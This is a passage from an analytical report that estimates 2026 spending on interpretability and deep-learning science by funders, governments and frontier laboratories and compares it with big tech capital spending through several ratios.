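The same dataset lists Transluce, Guide Labs, Tilde, Simplex and Decode Research as other young interpretability organisations. Guide Labs designs models to be interpretable from the start instead of analysing finished ones. Some of these organisations depend on donations rather than investors. According to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, the non-profit funder Astera describes Simplex as the main AI safety organisation it backs. Allowing up to $10 million a year for interpretability companies other than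 Goodfire seems reasonable, though this figure could easily be wrong by several million dollars.

Not all of this money is independent of the frontier laboratories, since Anthropic, which has its own interpretability team, invested in Goodfire's 2025 round. The groups of funders also overlap. Eric Schmidt, whose foundation runs the interpretability programme, invested in the company's 2026 round.

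### Governments

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that government money for AI safety overtook philanthropy around 2023, but its data on private grants are too incomplete to support this claim. Its dataset lists $177 million in individual grants from Open Philanthropy for all years, while the foundation's public database shows $409 million for 2025 alone. The 2025 figure is also larger than the roughly $340 million that the dataset lists for government programmes in all years.

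Most of the government money in the dataset paid for building up the field, evaluating models and making them robust. The largest item is about $159 million for the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government. Only a few government programmes clearly include research on model mechanisms.

#### United States

AI Forge is a joint programme of the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It funds university research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance (evidence that a system will behave as intended). Its second round offers about $1.5 million per project for one year, with first submissions due on 6 November 2026. Five projects would cost about $7.5 million, and twenty about $30 million. Interpretability is one of four subjects funded, so its share could be anything from a small fraction to more than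 half.

An earlier NSF programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, had $20 million for 2023 and 2024, and its scope included interpreting the internal logic of trained models. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of that, so adding the full $20 million to a total that already includes Open Philanthropy's grants would count the $5 million twice.

The Department of Defense also funds theoretical work. Ventsias (2026) reported in October that a team from Rutgers, Maryland and three other universities had received $7.5 million over five years. The team aims to develop a mathematical foundation for systems that learn from data and also reason with explicit rules. It plans to study how a system can compress structured knowledge without losing what it needs for reasoning. The main aim is to design better systems rather than to explain today's neural networks, so the $1.5 million a year counts as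 research into how models work only under a generous definition.

The US Energy Department's $434 million has another purpose, which is to apply AI to science. A chemist can use a neural network to predict which materials will conduct electricity without learning how the network makes its predictions. A grant for this work would pay for chemistry, with the network as one of the instruments.

#### United Kingdom and Canada

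The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million (about $35 million at $1.30 to the pound) for alignment research. Its backers include public bodies as well as Schmidt Sciences, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, so only part of the money comes from government.

*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects in the fund, each with $165,000 for one year and a possible extension for a second. In the one that clearly belongs to the science of deep learning, Yonatan Kahn at the University of Toronto will train networks on simulated data from high-energy physics. He will know exactly which quantities generated the data, so he can check whether a network has learned them or has found some other way to make good predictions. The method can also test how the structure of the data affects scaling laws, which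 is difficult with ordinary text because nobody knows what process produced it.

A second project arguably belongs there. Linglong Kong at the University of Alberta will study whether further training can reliably correct bad behaviour that a model develops after release. Of the other two projects, one uses game theory to secure groups of AI agents and the other uses statistics to estimate the chance of very rare failures. Between a quarter and a half of the Canadian projects concern model mechanisms. Applying those shares to the whole £27 million fund over two years gives roughly $4–9 million a year, though four projects are a weak guide to the rest of the fund.

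The UK has also promised up to £60 million for two new laboratories led by the University of Oxford and University College London. The detailed plans are mostly about inventing new kinds of AI, although UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, says the laboratories will rethink "how AI works" and "how AI learns", which sounds very close to research on model mechanisms.

The London laboratory will develop open-source models with new architectures that can run on widely available hardware. The Oxford laboratory, BOLD, will work on new learning algorithms, AI that cooperates with people, and robots. Ntumba's *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD* puts BOLD's share of the money at £30 million and describes its goal as tools that go beyond large language models. Some of this work may produce good theory, since a researcher who wants a better learning algorithm has a reason to find out why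 the current one works. But either laboratory could succeed without explaining any existing model.

According to *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*, the UK government will spend the £60 million over six years, only about $13 million a year, and will add computing power worth tens of millions of pounds. UKRI has so far released about £8 million to each laboratory and will decide on the rest after an assessment in autumn 2026. It seems fair to count none of this money in a low estimate and a quarter of it in a high one.

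### An annual estimate

The table below combines these figures into annual spending for 2026, in millions of dollars. The low estimate for governments assumes that AI Forge makes five awards in a year and that a quarter of the money goes to interpretability. The high estimate assumes twenty awards, with half of the money going to interpretability. The figure for the Simons Foundation is a guess, but leaving it out would certainly be wrong.

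The table omits university salaries and ordinary science grants for deep learning theory because nobody appears to count them separately. They could add tens of millions of dollars a year worldwide. The philanthropic and government rows include some of the same Alignment Project funding, but the overlap is much smaller than the uncertainty in either row.

| Source of money | Low | High | Main assumptions |
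|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety funders | 30 | 120 | A third of $1.85 billion pays for technical research, and 5–20% of that for interpretability |
| Simons Foundation | 2 | 10 | A guess |
| Venture capital | 15 | 60 | Goodfire spends $50–75 million a year, a third to two-thirds of it on research; other companies add up to $10 million |
| Governments | 5 | 30 | AI Forge and the Alignment Project; the high figure adds the defence award and a quarter of the new UK laboratories' money |
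| Total | about 50 | 220 | |

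## How AI laboratories divide compute and staff

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, nearly three-quarters of it on developing models rather than answering users. Almost all of the money went to cloud companies as rent. A laboratory's own bills give some idea of how it divides its computing power, which the cloud companies' capital spending does not show.

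### Research compute and inference

OpenAI showed investors its figures in September 2024, and journalists reported them. They included $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running trained models to answer users) and $1 billion for research. The $1 billion was only one year's share of the research cost, which OpenAI had spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed that the period was two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. It added this to the training cost, because outsiders do not know where OpenAI draws the line between research and training, for a total of $5 billion of research compute.

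If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, research compute would have been $6 billion. The figures include a projection for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch thinks the total is about right, since OpenAI had around $3.7 billion in revenue that year and lost a lot of money. The inference figure probably leaves out what Microsoft paid to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research's share fell that year, but research compute still grew by more than half. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That puts the 2025 budget at around $17 billion, with a little over $8 billion for research.

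Comparable figures exist for three other companies. Anthropic's come from press reports of its own "optimistic" projections in December 2025, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for the company somewhat speculative. Epoch AI derived the inference cost from a reported gross margin of 40%, which implies that serving customers cost the other 60% of Anthropic's $4.5 billion revenue, or $2.7 billion. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, are firmer because both companies published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars.

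| Company and period | Research compute | Inference | Research share of compute | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 5,000 | 1,800 | 74% | – |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 8,000 | about 8,000 | about 50% | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 60% | under 2,900 |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 142 | 38 | 79% | 48 |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 183 | 9 | 95% | 72 |

Anthropic's $2.9 billion covers staff and all its other costs, so its wage bill must be smaller than that. MiniMax spent three times as much on research compute as on staff, and Z.ai spent two and a half times as much. At such companies, the average researcher costs much less than the chips they use.

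Research at these companies uses a minority of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. If the other four divide their compute as OpenAI does, research at all five uses less than a quarter of the world's AI compute.

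### What the experiments are for

AI laboratories spend a small part of their research compute on final training runs, which produce the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024 (about $500 million out of $5 billion), 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai.

The largest item in OpenAI's $500 million was probably GPT-4.5, released in early 2025. Epoch estimated its cost from a range of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour each. For example, 60,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $350 million. Epoch used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona as evidence for the number of chips.

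For most other models the evidence is an estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in the run, which converts to dollars like this:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch's low estimate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, is 10²⁵ operations. A chip running at a quarter of its peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second completes 9 × 10¹⁷ operations in an hour. At that rate, the training run would need about 11 million chip-hours, which would cost $22 million at $2 an hour. The high estimate is five times as large. Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random combinations of such inputs to see how large the combined error could be for the two Chinese companies.

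MiniMax's share is the least certain. About 40% of its estimated spending on final runs comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2%, close to the other two. Epoch also gives almost the same research compute spending for nine months as for twelve, so one of those figures is probably wrong. If the twelve-month figure is too low, MiniMax's actual share is lower than estimated.

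Laboratories use the other 77–90% of research compute for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, and models they never release. Most of this work is meant to improve models. For example, a laboratory choosing between mixtures of training data tries them on small models and then on larger ones, to check that the best mixture stays best as the model grows.

Denain and Wu describe the experiments as exploration and suggest testing this by looking at companies that lag behind the leaders. Such companies can copy what already works, so they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model, to train its own. Z.ai does not clearly fit. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but laboratories probably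 spend most of their research compute on improving their next product.

Some of the experiments add to the science of deep learning. A team that fits a scaling law to a hundred small models learns something general about training, even if its employer only wants to plan the next run. Denain and Wu list basic research among the uses of OpenAI's compute but cannot say how much it received. Each 1% of OpenAI's research compute in 2025 was worth about $80 million, more than the low estimate of combined spending by all outside funders of research on model mechanisms. The laboratories could therefore be the largest funders of the science of deep learning, even though outsiders cannot show it.

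### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, and committed "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the work. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. A much later New Yorker investigation, as summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

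The wording made the promise hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last. The phrase "secured to date" also tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had in 2023. Epoch estimates that the company used the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If the 2023 figure is roughly what OpenAI had secured when it made the promise, keeping the promise under its most generous reading would have given the team about 21,000 chips. That would have been 5% of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2024 and just over 1% by the end of 2025.

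Superalignment's compute is still one of the few clues to how much a safety team inside a frontier laboratory gets. One to two per cent of the 2023 total is 1,000–2,000 chips, which would cost $18–36 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. The team had about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it, so this comes to $0.7–1.4 million per person a year. Older chips are cheaper, which would lower the figure. Interpretability received only part of this compute, because the team worked on alignment more broadly. Its best-known experiment used a weaker model to control a stronger one.

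### Safety teams and interpretability teams

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has surveyed AI companies about the size of their technical safety teams twice in the past year. The survey in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, asked each company to describe these teams and give the number of full-time technical staff in each. Five of the nine companies returned the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

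Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a centre that works on immediate product safety, such as filters for harmful requests. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, including mechanistic interpretability and the interpretability of the written reasoning models produce before answering. Anthropic listed an interpretability team and several others. Meta named teams for preparedness, red teaming, alignment and security, but none for interpretability. Google DeepMind appears to have left the question blank.

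The previous survey, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), was no more successful. OpenAI and Anthropic named teams without giving numbers, and Z.ai reported 20–30 people. Z.ai's figure the following July was about half that, but the two figures are not comparable. In December Z.ai counted three teams, including the one that handles the later stages of training, and in July it counted only the safety centre.

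Outside estimates of the number of safety staff at AI laboratories differ widely. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough estimate for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her total as about 373 safety staff out of more than 11,000 people, or 3.4%, with about 200 of the safety staff at OpenAI. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 604 worldwide.

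OpenAI has hired since 2025, but hardly enough to explain the gap between counts of 15 and 200 people. More likely, the count of 200 includes people who build safeguards for products, while the count of 15 is limited to research staff.

These counts give upper limits on the size of the interpretability teams. If Google DeepMind had 30 technical safety researchers of all kinds in 2025, its interpretability team had fewer than that, and OpenAI's had fewer than 15. Anthropic's team is probably the largest of the three. In a job advertisement, Anthropic calls interpretability one of its "core research bets" on safety and says the team is hiring research scientists and engineers, but does not give the team's size.

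Some of this staff time goes to applied work. Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Since mid-2024 he has become more pessimistic about ambitious attempts to explain whole models, according to *Neel Nanda*, a profile by MATS, which trains safety researchers. He now does less basic science and more work on practical problems such as monitoring models in use.

### A count of publications

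Publications are easier to count than staff. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety? (2026)*, a blogger collected 59 posts from OpenAI's website, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Gemini, Google's language model, estimated from each title how likely the publication was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The blogger counted a publication as safety research if that probability was at least about one half, then used a statistical model to estimate how the safety share of each company's publications had changed over time.

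The share of publications devoted to safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell clearly at Anthropic. This is the opposite of what Anthropic's reputation suggests. The blogger concludes that the reputation rests mostly on work from around 2023, but also offers a more innocent explanation, that Anthropic's product teams have started to publish more.

The decline does not necessarily mean less safety research, which may support the second explanation. If a company publishes eight safety posts out of ten in one year and twenty out of forty in a later year, the share drops from 80% to 50% while the number of safety posts more than doubles.

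The three collections also differ too much to support a ranking of the companies. Google DeepMind's is an index of papers that starts in 2023, whereas the other two are posts that each company chose to put on its website. OpenAI appears to be more selective than Anthropic about what it posts. The blogger admits these problems, and in a cross-post of the article calls the link between the count and real effort dubious.

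The count is an even weaker measure of spending on interpretability. It treats a paper that took two people a month as equal to one that took twenty people a year and thousands of chips. It also sorts papers by whether they are about safety, which overlaps only partly with interpretability. The count is useful mainly as a warning that a laboratory's reputation may lag behind what it publishes.

### An estimate of spending on interpretability

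The frontier laboratories probably spend between $60 million and $900 million a year on interpretability, and $250 million is a reasonable guess. The estimate is the number of people working on interpretability multiplied by the cost of employing each one and giving them chips.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability staff at all frontier laboratories | 50 | 100 | 150 |
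| Pay and overheads per person | $0.5 million | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Compute per person | $0.7 million | $1.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Total per year | $60 million | $250 million | $900 million |

The staff numbers are based on the assumption that roughly 15–40% of the 373 safety staff in Olson's count work on interpretability. Even the middle figure of 100 may be too high. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind still had only 45 technical safety researchers between them, all working on interpretability, Anthropic and the smaller laboratories would need another 55 to reach 100.

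Figures for staff costs are guesses, because the laboratories do not publish pay by team. Besides salaries, these costs include office space, support staff and company shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

Compute is the most uncertain of the three. The low figure is the lower estimate of compute spending per member of the Superalignment team, and the middle figure is slightly above the upper estimate. The middle figure would cover about 85 chips running all year at $2 an hour. The high figure is three times the highest pay, matching the ratio of research compute to staff costs at MiniMax. Interpretability researchers probably need less than that, because they mostly study models that others have already trained. But some of their methods train a second network to pick out patterns in the model being studied, which can take a lot of chips when that model is large.

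The laboratories have enough compute for the high estimate to be possible. If OpenAI again uses half of its compute for research in 2026, that compute will cost about $25 billion. The middle estimate includes $150 million of compute for interpretability at all the laboratories together, which is 0.6% of OpenAI's research compute alone, and the high estimate includes $675 million, or 2.7%. The estimate reaches $900 million only if all three assumptions are at the top of their ranges, so the true figure is much more likely to be in the lower half of the range.

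The estimate leaves out the cost of training the models that the researchers study, because the laboratories would train them anyway. Access to these models is a large benefit of working inside a laboratory, where a small team can examine a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build. The estimate also leaves out spending on the science of deep learning, which the laboratories pay for as part of their ordinary experiments.

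## How large the gap is under different counts

For every dollar of estimated 2026 spending on research into how models work, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend about $2,090 on long-lived assets. Other reasonable counts give ratios between 260 to 1 and 400 to 1. The table shows five counts, with amounts in billions of dollars.

| What is compared | Arithmetic | Ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
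| All capex and AI safety philanthropy | 730 ÷ 1.85 | 395 to 1 | – |
| All capex and research on mechanisms | 730 ÷ 0.35 | 2,090 to 1 | 650–6,600 |
| One year's charge for 2026 capex and research on mechanisms | 92 ÷ 0.35 | 260 to 1 | 80–840 |
| Capex for the laboratories' research and research on mechanisms | 100 ÷ 0.35 | 290 to 1 | 90–910 |
| Laboratories' research compute and their interpretability spending | 88 ÷ 0.25 | 350 to 1 | 100–1,470 |

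The $350 million for research on mechanisms is $250 million inside the frontier laboratories plus about $100 million outside them. The outside figure is below the middle of its $50–220 million range because the lower half is more likely. The ranges in the table reflect uncertainty about research spending, which could total between $110 million and $1.12 billion, but not errors in the hardware figures.

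The first ratio is much lower than the second because AI safety philanthropy also funds a lot of work other than research on mechanisms. Including the laboratories' own safety teams would lower it further. At $2.5 million a person for pay and compute, the 373 safety staff in Olson's count would cost about $930 million a year, which would reduce the ratio to about 260 to 1.

The first two ratios also include capex unrelated to AI. With the rough estimate of $530 billion for AI capex alone, they fall to about 290 to 1 and 1,510 to 1.

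### Spreading the cost of hardware over its life

A data centre bought this year will run for several years, so arguably only part of its cost belongs to 2026. A rough calculation applies Alphabet's split and useful lives, as quoted by Fitzgerald, to all four companies. It assumes 20 years for buildings, for which Alphabet gives a range of seven to 40.

- Servers and networking: $730 billion × 65% ÷ 6 = $79.1 billion a year
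- Buildings: $730 billion × 35% ÷ 20 = $12.8 billion a year
- Total: about $92 billion a year

The choice of 20 years matters fairly little. The total would be $85 billion if every building lasted 40 years, and $116 billion if every building lasted seven.

Dividing $92 billion by $350 million gives 260 to 1, but this understates the gap for two reasons. First, the companies are still depreciating what they bought earlier. They spent about $250 billion in 2024, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta alone spent roughly $290 billion in 2025. On the same assumptions, those purchases add $68 billion a year, for a total of $160 billion and a ratio of about 460 to 1. Second, if the four companies kept buying $730 billion of assets every year, the yearly charge would eventually reach $730 billion.

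The other problem is that research can also stay useful for years. The $92 billion charge is one-eighth of the hardware's purchase price, which implies an average life of about eight years. If the cost of research is also spread over eight years, it falls to $44 million a year and the ratio goes back to about 2,100 to 1. Nobody knows how long a typical interpretability finding remains useful, and some probably go out of date with the model they describe. But counting the full cost of research in one year, and only an eighth of the cost of hardware, assumes that every finding is worthless after a year.

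Annualised capex is therefore useful for calculating what this year's machines cost to own for a year. Cash is the better measure for comparing what people choose to spend on hardware and on research in 2026.

### How much of the hardware the laboratories use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five leading laboratories used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Later estimates from Epoch AI suggest that their share may have been close to half. In equivalents of the Nvidia H100 chip, the central estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.62 million for xAI, now called SpaceXAI, for a total of about 6.1 million. Google DeepMind's figure is especially uncertain and could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

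The world total of running chips depends on how quickly buyers install them. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five laboratories' share was 38%. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and their share was 51%. It is therefore likely but not certain that the five laboratories' share was less than half.

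Much of the remaining compute is used for ordinary business. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which rents some of it to outside customers and uses some to run Google's own models for businesses. Outside analysts think about half of Meta's AI compute is used to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram.

If the laboratories get 38% of the compute bought with this year's $530 billion of AI capex, and use half of that share for research, as OpenAI did in 2025, their research would account for about $100 billion of the capex. That is 290 times the spending on research into how models work. This is probably a better comparison than total capex, because it excludes the machines that answer users' questions or rank advertisements.

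The 38% may be too low for machines bought in 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the industry. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples, which gives them about 80% within five years. The estimate also assumes that the four companies' hardware is used like everyone else's. These four and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the remaining 29% could be used quite differently without changing the world average much.

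### Comparing budgets inside the laboratories

The last row of the table compares spending on research compute with spending on interpretability, both of which the same managers control. It starts from the estimate of $25 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026. OpenAI had 28% of the five laboratories' compute at the end of 2025. If that share holds and all five use half of their compute for research, they will use about $88 billion of research compute at OpenAI's prices. Dividing this by the central estimate of $250 million for interpretability gives a ratio of about 350 to 1.

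The prices OpenAI pays are too high to use for Google, which designs many of its own chips and does not pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) suggests that Google may pay less than half as much as OpenAI for the same computing power. Halving the amount counted for Google DeepMind reduces the total to about $77 billion and the ratio to about 310 to 1.

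A bigger problem is that the denominator leaves out the laboratories' spending on the science of deep learning, which none of them publishes. If they spent 1% of the $88 billion on it, that would add $880 million to the $350 million estimated for all research on mechanisms. The 2,090 to 1 ratio, the largest in the table, would then fall to about 590 to 1.

Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total research and development expenses for 2025 at $19 billion, of which about $8 billion was compute. If all 15 OpenAI safety researchers in the lower count had worked on interpretability, at $2.5 million each, they would have cost $38 million, or 0.2% of that total. If 40% of the 200 people in Olson's higher count had worked on it, the cost would still be only about $200 million.

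This percentage is the right starting point for comparisons with drug companies and chipmakers, because statistics on basic research in those industries usually give its share of research and development, which excludes a chipmaker's factories. The ratio of 2,090 to 1 is not comparable with such a share because it includes data centres on one side.

The 0.2% covers OpenAI's interpretability team, which is not the same as its basic research. Some interpretability is applied work, and excluding it would lower the share, while including the science of deep learning would raise it. Each 1% of OpenAI's research compute used for the science of deep learning would add about 0.4 percentage points, twice the interpretability team's share. So OpenAI could be doing much less basic research than a drug company or about as much, depending on how its researchers use their chips.

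### Ratios that other people quote

People were quoting ratios like these long before the current building boom. A 2017 forum answer, *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend on*, says that AI research gets "something like 100 times as much funding" as AI safety research. This ratio covers only research, so it excludes data centres that serve customers. The answer uses it to argue that it would be odd to put only 1% of a project's effort into making sure it does what it should.

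More recently, people have cited a ratio of 2,000 to 1 between spending on making AI more powerful and spending on making it safe. Shortform's *AI Expert Warns*, a summary of a podcast interview with the technology critic Tristan Harris, credits the ratio to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Its similarity to the 2,090 to 1 in the table is a coincidence, since safety covers much more than research on mechanisms. With this year's $1.85 billion of safety philanthropy, this ratio would require $3.7 trillion of spending on AI's power, about five times the four companies' planned capex. It may be based on an earlier year, when safety funding was much smaller, or on a narrower definition of safety.

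Russell (2023) makes a different comparison in his evidence to the US Senate, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*. He cites a report by Ian Hogarth, then head of the British government's AI taskforce, that eight organisations had raised $20 billion in three months to develop AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. He notes that this was about ten times the budget of the US National Science Foundation for the same period. The foundation pays for research in many sciences, so the ratio does not measure safety spending. It also compares money that companies had raised, and might take years to spend, with three months of a government budget.

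Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* gives a range of 200–1,200 to 1 for spending on AI's capabilities compared with spending on safety, depending on how one counts. The table's ratio of 395 to 1 falls within this range, although its numerator is capex and leaves out salaries.

Some ratios compare AI safety spending with spending outside AI. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* compares the US military budget of about $800 billion with roughly $0.1 billion for AI safety, a ratio of 8,000 to 1. The comparison is meant to show how seriously a government takes different threats.

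The 2026 figures can also give a ratio of 10,000 to 1, since the four companies' total capex is 3,300–14,600 times what funders outside the laboratories spend on research into mechanisms. This range leaves out the laboratories' own interpretability teams, which probably spend more than all the outside funders together.

### The value of another dollar

None of these ratios measures what another dollar of either kind of spending would achieve. A field that receives very little money may have good projects waiting for funding, or it may have run out of people who can do the work, and the ratio would be the same either way.

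*The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* describes a race between AI capabilities and alignment research, and argues that doubling the funding for alignment should help about as much as halving the funding for capabilities. If that were true, a larger gap would make funding alignment a cheaper way to help. Doubling this year's safety philanthropy would cost $1.85 billion, while halving the four companies' capex would mean cutting $365 billion.

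The argument assumes that the outcome of the race depends on the ratio between the two budgets, which may not be true. The second $1.85 billion could achieve far less than the first if progress in alignment research depends on one difficult idea, or more if many good researchers have no access to chips. The letter's first-principles reasoning cannot establish which case applies.

A model by Stanford economist Charles Jones, based on the value of reducing risk, suggests that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP on reducing the risks of AI (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). That is roughly $330 billion a year, nearly 180 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety expected in 2026. Jones says he cannot give the exact amount but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

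American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. Even a fairly small chance of catastrophe can then justify enormous spending, provided the spending reduces that chance. The size of that reduction is the hardest number to estimate, and it can't be inferred from the size of the gap. Jones's figure also covers every way of reducing AI risk, so it isn't an estimate of how much should go to research on how models work.

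## The incentives to fund hardware

When managers set next year's budget, they care much more about what another dollar would bring in than about the ratio of hardware to research spending. For hardware, they can estimate that return unusually well, because engineers can forecast how much a larger training run will improve a model and customers often agree to pay for machines before they are installed. American tax law also adds a little to the incentive to buy hardware.

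### Forecasting the technical return

A laboratory can use a scaling law to estimate a model's error before it pays for the training run. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used this form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word.
- N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on.
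- E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and B are constants that set the size of the error from having too few weights and too little data.
- α and β set how fast those two errors shrink as N and D grow.

The DeepMind team fitted the formula to more than 400 training runs and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For the team's own model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

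Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so ten times the compute allows 3.2 times as many weights and 3.2 times as many tokens. The predicted error becomes 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118, or about 1.86. The reducible error, which is everything above E, falls by 29%, or 30% with a slightly better split between weights and data, but the total error falls by only 4%. The typical probability the model gives the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%, and a perfect model would reach only 18.5%.

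An earlier scaling law looks much less favourable. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.057. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares this with an exponent of −0.155 for the DeepMind formula and applies both to the reducible error. Ten times the compute then cuts that error by 12% under the earlier law and 30% under the DeepMind formula.

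The comparison is a little unfair to Kaplan's older law because it had no E. Its 12% applied to the whole error, while Hoffmann's formula predicts 4% of the whole for a model like Chinchilla.

The more useful correction was to Kaplan's advice on dividing compute between model size and data. His team had advised a laboratory with ten times the compute to make its model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow in equal proportion. It attributed the difference partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the changes to the weights shrink during training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for short and long runs, which made the short runs look worse than they could have been. Later researchers traced much of the remaining difference to the small size of Kaplan's models and how his team counted weights.

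DeepMind tested the new advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an older model with four times as many weights that was trained on about a fifth of the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad exam benchmark, and Gopher scored 60%. A laboratory that followed the 2020 advice would have bought a useful amount of compute but divided it badly between model size and data.

Forecasts of this kind can work over a very wide range of compute. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted the model's final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The fitted numbers are uncertain, and when Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the DeepMind data in 2024, they got exponents that imply a 34% cut instead of 30%. But a manager who asks for $500 million to train a model can show the board a forecast, and few people who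 propose basic research have anything comparable.

### Contracts, resale and loans

A data centre can have years of guaranteed income before it opens. Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion for cloud services through April 2036, even if it uses less, and can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract, according to Mint's *Explained*. *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports a similar promise to Microsoft of at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, or nearly $7 billion a year. OpenAI agreed in February to buy another $100 billion of computing from Amazon over eight years, according to Observer's *Why Andy Jassy Is Building AWS Faster Than Its Sales Are Growing* (2026).

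Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments range from $518 billion to $807 billion. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), the lower figure comes from a Reuters report on an earlier, confidential version of the company's prospectus. Anthropic had to pay about 80% of that $518 billion, or roughly $414 billion, whether or not it used the capacity. The higher figure, from MarketWatch, also includes spending that may never happen, so the lower figure better indicates how much suppliers can count on receiving.

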